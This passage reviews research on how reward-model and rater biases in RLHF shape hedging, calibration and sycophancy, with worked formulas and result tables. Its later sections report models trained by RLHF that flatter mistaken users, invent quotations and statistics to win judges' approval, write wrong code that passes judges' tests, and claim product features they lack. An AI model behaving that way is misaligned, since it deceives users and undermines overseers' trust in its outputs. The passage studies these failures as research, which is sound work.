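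These differences are small, and counting phrases can't fully explain them. The two answers in a pair usually differ in content too, and a model may hedge more when it has less to say, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) controlled for this better by using outputs generated with different degrees of assertiveness, and found that raters preferred the more assertive ones. This is compatible with the phrase counts, because "Zermelo died in Berlin" is assertive without containing any emphatic phrase. Assertiveness also distorted the raters' judgements when they marked errors, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

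Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on the four datasets. They used it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?", but each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. This order matches the raters' choices, but the gaps are far larger than those choices imply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means that the plain reply should win 99.7% of comparisons. If hedged answers lost 54 comparisons out of 100 and nothing else differed, the gap would be only $\log(54/46) \approx 0.16$. The test itself may account for part of the excess, since a reply that stops before the answer is unlike the text on which the reward model was trained. The scores are therefore good evidence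 that the reward model had learned a bias against hedges, but weak evidence of how strongly that bias affects complete answers.

Hiring more raters would not remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain the statistics for a different case, in which stressful working conditions alter what raters prefer. They have no data showing that this happens, but their reasoning applies to any shared preference. Collecting more labels cancels out errors that are independent and centred on the right answer, but if a tendency pushes most raters in the same direction, more labels only make the reward model estimate that tendency more precisely. Majority voting can even strengthen it, because a preference shared by 54% of raters decides well over 54% of panel verdicts when the panels are large.

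### Agreement with the user

Raters also respond to whether an answer agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowd-workers had judged Anthropic's assistants for helpfulness. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

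No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points when the others stayed the same. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features. Truthfulness also raised that chance, so the data reward both features, which conflict when the user is wrong.

To test whether a reward model scores agreement above correction, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They scored the replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model. Sycophantic replies, which agreed with the user convincingly, beat bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions they still lost to sycophantic replies 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also generally preferred the explained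 corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

The crowd-workers probably made mistakes because they had no internet access and couldn't tell which reply was right. Flattery is an unlikely reason, since they were judging someone else's conversation. The sycophantic replies were also unusually persuasive because each was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. Ordinary sycophantic replies would probably win less often.

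A second difficulty is that agreement is often correct. For example, a model should agree with a user who says that Zermelo died in Freiburg. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated preferences for agreement by whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to grade answers from hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using the models, and Community Alignment collects judgements from people in five countries to study differences in values. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

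| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, raters preferred agreement much more strongly when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data don't support the simple account that raters generally reward flattery. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, because its voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. But even when raters favour agreement for good reasons, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly without checking the claim, because doing so predicts the labels well if most users in the data are right.

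### What reward models score highly

A reward model might score a confident answer higher simply because the answer is better. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ruled this out by comparing copies of the same answer with different stated confidence. They took answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and added a line to each copy giving its confidence as a random number, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. A prompt explained the scale to the reward model. For the better answer in each pair, a good reward model should score the high-confidence copy higher, and for the worse answer, the low-confidence copy.

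The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested scored both better and worse answers higher when they carried a high confidence number than when they carried a low one. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the models picked the worse one much more often than they did without the numbers. Tulu 2, a chat model trained with DPO, had the same bias in the scores implied by its own probabilities. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidences, so the models had probably learned to favour confident wording and extended this to the numbers.

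Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a similar test with confidence expressed in words. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, trivia, general knowledge and reasoning. Their ideal ranking, from best to worst, is a right answer stated plainly, a right answer with a hedge, a wrong answer with a hedge, and a wrong answer stated plainly. They tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used.

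All five models scored wrong plain answers higher than wrong hedged ones overall. The only exception on an individual benchmark was AllenAI's model on the trivia questions, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. Hedging the right answer also made the models less likely to score it above a plain wrong answer, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The results below are averages of the published figures over the four benchmarks.

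| Reward model | Wrong hedged beats wrong plain | Right plain beats wrong plain | Right hedged beats wrong plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 50% | 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 59% | 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 76% | 53% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 75% | 52% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 73% | 46% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led the ranking, yet it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy dropped the least, but it started near chance and had little room to fall. The newer models are much better at recognising right answers, but hedging removes most of that advantage. All the questions had known answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in advice or open discussion.

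### When a reward model teaches hedging

A chat model in reinforcement learning moves towards whichever wording earns more on average. Suppose the reward model scores a right plain answer 1, a right hedged answer 0.8, a wrong hedged answer 0.3 and a wrong plain answer 0. If the chat model has a chance $p$ of being right, a plain answer earns $p$ on average. A hedged answer earns

$$0.8p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.$$

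Plain and hedged answers earn the same reward at $p = 0.6$, so hedging earns more only when the chance of being right is below 60%. At a 90% chance, a plain answer earns 0.9 and a hedged one 0.75. At 30%, the plain answer earns 0.3 and the hedged one 0.45.

For other scores, write $R$ for a right answer and $W$ for a wrong one. As long as hedging costs something on right answers and gains something on wrong ones, the threshold is

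$$p^* = \frac{W_{\text{hedged}} - W_{\text{plain}}}{(W_{\text{hedged}} - W_{\text{plain}}) + (R_{\text{plain}} - R_{\text{hedged}})}.$$

The numerator is the reward a hedge gains on a wrong answer, and the denominator is that gain plus the reward a hedge loses on a right one. The ideal ranking of Fein and colleagues ensures that neither the gain nor the loss is negative, but it doesn't fix their sizes. If hedging lowered the reward for right answers by only 0.02 and still raised it for wrong ones by 0.3, the model would do best to hedge whenever it was less than 94% sure.

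If we swap the two scores for wrong answers, the plain one earns 0.3 and the hedged one earns 0. Fein and colleagues found that plain wrong answers scored higher than hedged ones in most of their tests.

| Chance of being right | Plain, ideal order | Hedged, ideal order | Plain, wrong answers swapped | Hedged, wrong answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
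| 30% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

With the scores swapped, a plain answer gets a higher reward than a hedged one at every level of certainty, and the gap is largest where the model is most likely to be wrong. Even a chat model with an accurate internal estimate of its chance of being right would learn to leave that estimate out of its answers. Stronger optimisation would make the problem worse, because it moves the model further towards the wording that gets the higher reward.

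The example assumes that the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose instead that it misclassifies a quarter of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones, then applies the four original scores based on its classification. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then has a chance of $0.25 + 0.5p$ of being classified as right. The chat model does best to hedge when this is below 60%, so the threshold for $p$ rises to 70%. If the reward model classifies only 60% of answers correctly, no answer has more than a 60% chance of being classified as right, and hedging everything is at least as good as any other policy. At 50%, its classifications carry no information, and it can only teach the chat model to hedge always or never, depending on which wording scores higher on average. A reward model can therefore teach the chat model to hedge more on wrong answers than on right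 ones only on subjects where the reward model can tell them apart better than chance.

### Needless hedges

Readers have good reason to dislike some hedges. If the model is almost sure of the answer, "I think Zermelo died in Freiburg, but I'm not certain" wastes the reader's time, and a rater who prefers the plain "Freiburg" is following the ideal ranking. InstructGPT's long, hedging answers to simple questions show that preference training can leave a model with too many hedges. The phrase counts by Zhou and colleagues don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they can't show how much of the raters' dislike was justified.

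In a user experiment in the same paper, participants saw difficult questions about capital cities with replies from an imaginary AI system, and decided whether to rely on each reply or look up the answer later. When they saw only the start of a reply, they relied on it almost 90% of the time if it was plain or emphatic, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time if it was hedged. People thus took a plain statement as a sign of certainty, so a model that never hedges will seem certain of everything.

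In later versions, participants saw whole answers and learned after each round whether the answer was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. When every wrong answer was hedged and no right answer was, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. In another version, five right answers in the first 20 rounds had needless hedges. Participants made the correct decision only 66% of the time in those rounds, but 98% of the time once the hedges became accurate. In a third version, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds sounded certain. Participants were then correct 76% of the time, and only 86% of the time in the accurate rounds that followed. False certainty therefore did less damage at first than needless hedges, but its effect lasted longer. Each version had only 25 participants. Half of all answers were also wrong, which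 makes hedges more useful than they would be in a model that is usually right.

A reader can dislike needless hedges and still prefer that wrong answers be hedged. In the worked example, a reader who finds hedges very annoying might give a right hedged answer 0.5 instead of 0.8. The threshold drops from 60% to 37.5%, so the model learns to hedge less, but still hedges when it is probably wrong. Hedging disappears only when the reward model also scores wrong hedged answers no higher than wrong plain ones, and scoring them that way doesn't help readers who want to know when to check an answer.

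### Better instructions and better judges

Raters could be told to follow the ideal ranking by first checking whether each answer is right, then preferring the plain version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests using a selected group of trained raters with incentives to be accurate. Neither proposal's effect on the reward model has been measured. Zhou and colleagues also consider swapping the labels on some existing comparisons, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

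Instructions about tone can't work if raters don't know which answers are right. The crowd-workers in the misconception experiment had no fact-checking tools, and they did worst on the hardest items, where such tools would probably help most. Sharma and colleagues did not repeat the test with tools, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Checking also takes time, so a developer with a fixed budget would collect fewer comparisons.

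The three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared offer indirect evidence that how judgements are collected matters. Raters for hh-rlhf chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, voters on Chatbot Arena chose the answer they liked, and the project behind Community Alignment sought a range of values. Only Community Alignment showed almost no overall preference for agreement. But the datasets also differ in their users, questions and answers, and Community Alignment had many ties, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instructions.

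Developers can replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. This makes the standard explicit, but a well-meant rubric can still reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. This effect is modest, even though the values were chosen to produce it. Values drawn at random had effects in both directions.

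### Rewarding confidence on better answers

Leng and colleagues tried to correct the reward without any new judgements from people. Their first method, PPO-M, changes the reward model. It takes the answer that a rater chose, $y_w$, and the one passed over, $y_l$, and makes a copy of each with high confidence $h$ and one with low confidence $l$. It then continues to train an existing reward model with the loss

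$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w,h) - r(y_w,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_l,l) - r(y_l,h)\big).$$

The first term trains the reward model to score the chosen answer higher when it comes with high confidence, and the second trains it to score the rejected answer higher when it comes with low confidence. Ordinary PPO then trains the chat model against the corrected reward model, using some prompts that include a request to state confidence.

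The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it. When an answer includes a confidence, the procedure removes it and scores the rest, which gives $\hat r$. It compares this score with a running average of recent scores, $\bar r$, and sets the reward at

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 earns 4.6 with a confidence of 90% but only 1.8 with 20%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with 90% and 0.6 with 20%. Confidence raises the reward of an above-average answer and lowers that of a below-average one.

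Both methods use the reward model's or the rater's preference as a substitute for correctness. If a rater chose the better written of two wrong answers, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence on it. Neither method does much to reward the chat model for stating an intermediate confidence. In PPO-C the reward is linear in $s$, so stating 100% maximises the expected reward when an answer's expected score is above average, and stating 0% maximises it when the expected score is below average. A proper scoring rule would give a model that is 70% sure the highest expected reward for saying "70%", but PPO-C does not.

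Leng and colleagues tested both methods on two models and six benchmarks. These are the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Benchmark | ECE: PPO | ECE: PPO-M | ECE: PPO-C | AUROC: PPO | AUROC: PPO-M | AUROC: PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
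| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Calibration improved on every benchmark. Average ECE fell from 0.41 with ordinary PPO to 0.37 with PPO-M and 0.33 with PPO-C, while accuracy stayed about the same. Discrimination hardly changed, with average AUROC between 0.54 and 0.56 for all three. The methods mostly made the models less confident overall, and gave users little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The models also remained very overconfident. On GSM8K, the PPO-M model was right 12% of the time, but its ECE of 0.84 implies an average confidence of about 96%.

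The same idea worked better with DPO. Leng and colleagues added the two confidence terms to the DPO loss and continued training a Mistral 7B model that had already gone through DPO. With direct answers, AUROC rose on all six benchmarks, from 0.58 to 0.72 on SciQ and from 0.57 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA. ECE fell on five of the six, including a drop from 0.29 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA. Some of the gain came from the extra training data, since continuing ordinary DPO on the same pairs also reduced ECE on TruthfulQA, to 0.21.

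None of these methods much reduced general ability. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of 10, the Llama model scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. However, the calibration results all concern confidence scores that the model gave when prompted for them. Leng and colleagues did not test whether the same training made its ordinary wording more cautious.

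### Correcting the reward model from inside

Fein and colleagues corrected the response to hedged wording without retraining the reward model. They recorded the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$, after it had read each of several hundred answers with a hedge and the same answers without one. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1, that stands for hedging. Before the last layer computes a score, the method removes the part of the internal state that lies along this direction:

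$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

If the reward model's response to hedges depended only on this direction, hedged and plain versions of an answer should then get nearly equal scores.

The average drop in accuracy from hedging a right answer fell from 22.6 percentage points to about zero. Hedged wrong answers now beat plain wrong ones 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, up from 5% to 34%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests general quality, stayed at 70.1%.

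The remaining preference about hedging mostly depended on whether the reward model could recognise the right answer. The right answer still did better without a hedge when the model could recognise it, and the hedged version usually won when it could not, though on school mathematics two of the models still favoured the plain one. This is close to what the threshold example requires, but win rates don't show the size of the gains and losses, so they don't determine the threshold. Fein and colleagues also did not train a chat model on the corrected scores to see when it would hedge.

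Results for stated confidence were less consistent. Fein and colleagues used each reward model to select "low", "medium" or "high" confidence for an answer, then measured how well the selected level correlated with whether the model had ranked the right answer first. Removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, which had been the best calibrated of the five. Removing only half of each direction still improved the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B and left it unchanged in Skywork-Llama-8B. A developer would therefore have to test each reward model before deciding how much to remove.

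This kind of correction was harder to apply to agreement with the user. On questions the reward models could otherwise answer, they favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. The reason may be that raters reward agreement most when the user's claim is valid, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in hh-rlhf, so a reward model can learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

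Sharma and colleagues got a partial improvement by starting each conversation the reward model reads with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With this addition, the Claude 2 reward model picked truthful replies somewhat more often when choosing the best of many replies from a deliberately sycophantic model. A much larger improvement was possible. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the addition picked a sycophantic reply from 4,096 candidates about 75% of the time, while a judge that always preferred the truth would have had to pick one only about 25% of the time.

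## Optimising against the reward: how small biases grow

If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to plain wording or agreement, the chat model trained against it can end up producing them far more often. The size of the effect depends on the KL penalty, which limits how far reinforcement learning can move the chat model from the reference model. If the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can almost eliminate the lower-scoring kind of answer.

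### What the KL penalty allows

The optimum from which DPO is derived multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. For any two answers to the same prompt, the new odds are therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}.$$

Only the reward gap divided by $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

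Suppose a model writes "Zermelo died in Berlin" half the time and adds "I think" and "I'm not certain" the other half, and the reward model scores the plain version one point higher. At $\beta = 0.5$, optimisation raises the odds of a plain answer from 1 to $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the model gives it 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.25$, the odds rise to $e^4 \approx 55$, or 98% of the time. Hedging learned in instruction fine-tuning offers limited protection, since a model that hedged this answer 90% of the time would hedge it only 14% of the time after optimisation at $\beta = 0.25$.

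A much smaller bias can have a similar effect. If raters prefer plain answers 54% of the time, the implied reward gap is 0.16, which turns an even split into 83/17 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 96/4 at $\beta = 0.05$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the general rule for two answers, which holds for both RLHF and DPO. If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer, its optimal probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, p^{1/\beta}$. When the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the trained model matches the raters' split at $\beta = 1$, and a smaller $\beta$ increases the majority answer's share. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that if the reference model gives one answer a higher probability, the result differs from the raters' split even at $\beta = 1$.

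The same arithmetic applies to the choice between two factual answers. Suppose a model answers "Freiburg" 60% of the time and "Berlin" 40%, and the raters are just as unsure, so they prefer "Freiburg" in 60% of comparisons. The reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of "Freiburg" become $1.5 \times 1.5^{10} \approx 86$, so the model gives that answer about 99% of the time, even though neither it nor the raters have any new information about Zermelo.

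This sharpening improves accuracy. If the 60% answer is right 60% of the time across many questions, a randomly drawn answer is right 52% of the time before optimisation ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$) and nearly 60% afterwards, because the model almost always gives the likelier answer. But its confidence, as measured by answer probabilities or agreement among repeated samples, rises to about 99%, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.39. The model could still state a confidence of 60% in words if its training rewarded that.

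Better reward models would not remove the pressure towards a single answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that without a KL penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this pressure comes from maximising expected reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) discusses this loss of variety together with OpenAI's finding that RLHF worsened GPT-4's calibration.

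However, the formula does not prove that every preference-trained model is overconfident. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that whether the optimum is narrower than the range of human answers depends on the reward, the reference model and the human answers. Real training also stops short of the optimum.

### When optimisation increases agreement

With more than two possible replies, a single reward gap no longer describes the situation. Some replies that agree with a mistaken user score well and others badly, and the same is true of corrections. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes agreement more common overall. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let $w = e^{r/\beta}$ be the weight by which optimisation multiplies the reply's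 probability. The change in the rate of agreement is then

$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(A, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

where $p$ is the reference model's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of its agreeing and correcting replies. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$.

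For example, suppose a user believes that Zermelo died in Berlin, and the reference model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correction, then at $\beta = 0.25$ agreement rises to 65%.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the reference model almost never agrees, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is sure of its facts, whatever the user thinks, is nearly immune. That holds only while the weights are moderate. In the example, an agreement rate of 1% would rise to 7%, but it would rise to more than 99% if the reward gap were ten times $\beta$. In practice, training might never reach that rate, because the model has to produce an agreeing reply before the algorithm can reward it.

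When the penalty is strong, the model moves only a little and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. With a weaker penalty, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase agreement even if the average reward is higher for corrections. Suppose that all corrections score 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10% score 5, for an average of 0.5. Starting from an even split, agreement falls to 49% at $\beta = 10$ but rises to 85% at $\beta = 1$. A reward model that usually scores corrections higher can therefore still increase agreement if it gives very high scores to a few persuasive agreeing replies.

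### Which rater biases get through

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction bear on it. For each such pair, take the probability $P$ that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, convert it to log-odds and average:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ agrees and $y_0$ corrects. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, $B$ equals the average reward gap. Under a strong penalty, a positive $B$ then means that training increases agreement.

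$B$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet $B$ is about −0.09, because the strong preference against agreement in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences for it in the other nine. If the choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, a small positive $B$ may not produce a reward gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive when $B$ is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs.

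Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might have such a bias because they find agreement more supportive or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shared beliefs should matter most when people judge replies to their own prompts, so the researchers conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent rating. They did not test the conjecture. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own prompts, and they strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims. This preference fits the conjecture but could have other causes.

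### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the example where agreement rose from 20% to 65%, this gives $\lambda = 0.5$, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 20%. The model trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all models that agree no more often than the reference model. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what else RLHF taught, but it also keeps any sycophancy the reference model already had.

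The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so it avoids the problem Fein and colleagues had of discouraging agreement with users who are right. But the developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief and be able to detect agreement reliably. Softer forms of agreement, such as selective framing, are hard to detect, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty.

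Their experiments tested the earlier steps. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken view, they generated 64 replies under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a separate instruction-tuned model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies led to more agreement on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and to more correction on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training.

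The direction of the reward gap therefore predicted the direction of change. The figure of 30% to 40% is less certain, because the instructions may also have changed the tone of the replies, and a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging or assertive tone would appear to reward agreement. On most prompts the correction received the higher reward, so stronger optimisation would make the model more truthful on those prompts.

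### Approval without accuracy

Reward models are trained to predict raters' judgements, so a model that learns to exploit a reward model may also learn to mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge answers from the same models before and after RLHF. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers hired online, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. On APPS, a programming benchmark, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

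Wen and colleagues trained the QuALITY model with two rewards. The task-specific one came from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
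|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 on APPS, while the models hardly improved at either task.

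On QuALITY, the models invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, they made up quotations and statistics that the judges found convincing. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of a made-up quotation full of figures. The models also picked real lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, and contradicted themselves less. In programming, wrong programs became harder to read after RLHF and often passed every test the judge wrote.

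The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Reinforcement learning itself doesn't explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their wrong answers misled judges far less often.

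### Rewards for satisfaction and for agreement

In Wen's experiment, the model might have been mistaken about the answers it defended. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what information the model had in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title uses Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to their truth. Their shopping assistant had a table of product features, while the customer saw only the prices and asked for a particular feature. For the cheapest product, the table listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left the entry blank. Liang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

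| Information given to the assistant | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of replies then received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. To check whether the model still represented the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave each option. After RLHF, its claims to customers depended much less on these probabilities. They conclude that the model could still represent the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. Its token probabilities could therefore remain informative even though its wording no longer was.

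Vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some" became 26.8% more common, while unsupported claims increased by 55.6%. The model used these qualifiers to avoid definite statements, so their increase is not a sign of better calibration. These figures are less reliable than those in the table, because another language model labelled the wording and human raters agreed only weakly with one another about it. The shop task also rewarded deception unusually strongly, because customers could not check a claim before rating the reply. If they could, the same training might reward more accurate statements.

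Neither experiment measured ECE. Sahoo (2026) measured it in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, after directly rewarding a model for agreeing with wrong answers. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt. Each prompt suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. A reply scored 1 point for agreeing with it, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for anything else, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". After 750 steps, ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a version with ordinary SFT.

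These differences are far too small to support the "collapse" in the title. If training had no effect, a difference of 0.006 or more would still arise by chance about 38% of the time. Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. But the experiment is also weak evidence that sycophantic rewards leave calibration intact. Sahoo took each wrong answer from another question, so many were absurd. In one prompt, the user suggested Keanu Reeves as the painter of *The Dance Class*. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of the three prompts Sahoo checked. With four replies per prompt, a model that agrees 1% of the time produces an agreeing reply for only about 4% of prompts, which gives the algorithm little to reinforce. The calibration test used questions without a user's opinion, so it could miss damage that appears only when a user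 suggests an answer.

### Short judging times and small models

A QuALITY passage averages about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,800 words, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. The judges had three minutes, enough to search for a quotation but not to follow the whole text. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With more time they might have caught many of the invented quotations, so the increase in false positives may not apply to careful experts.

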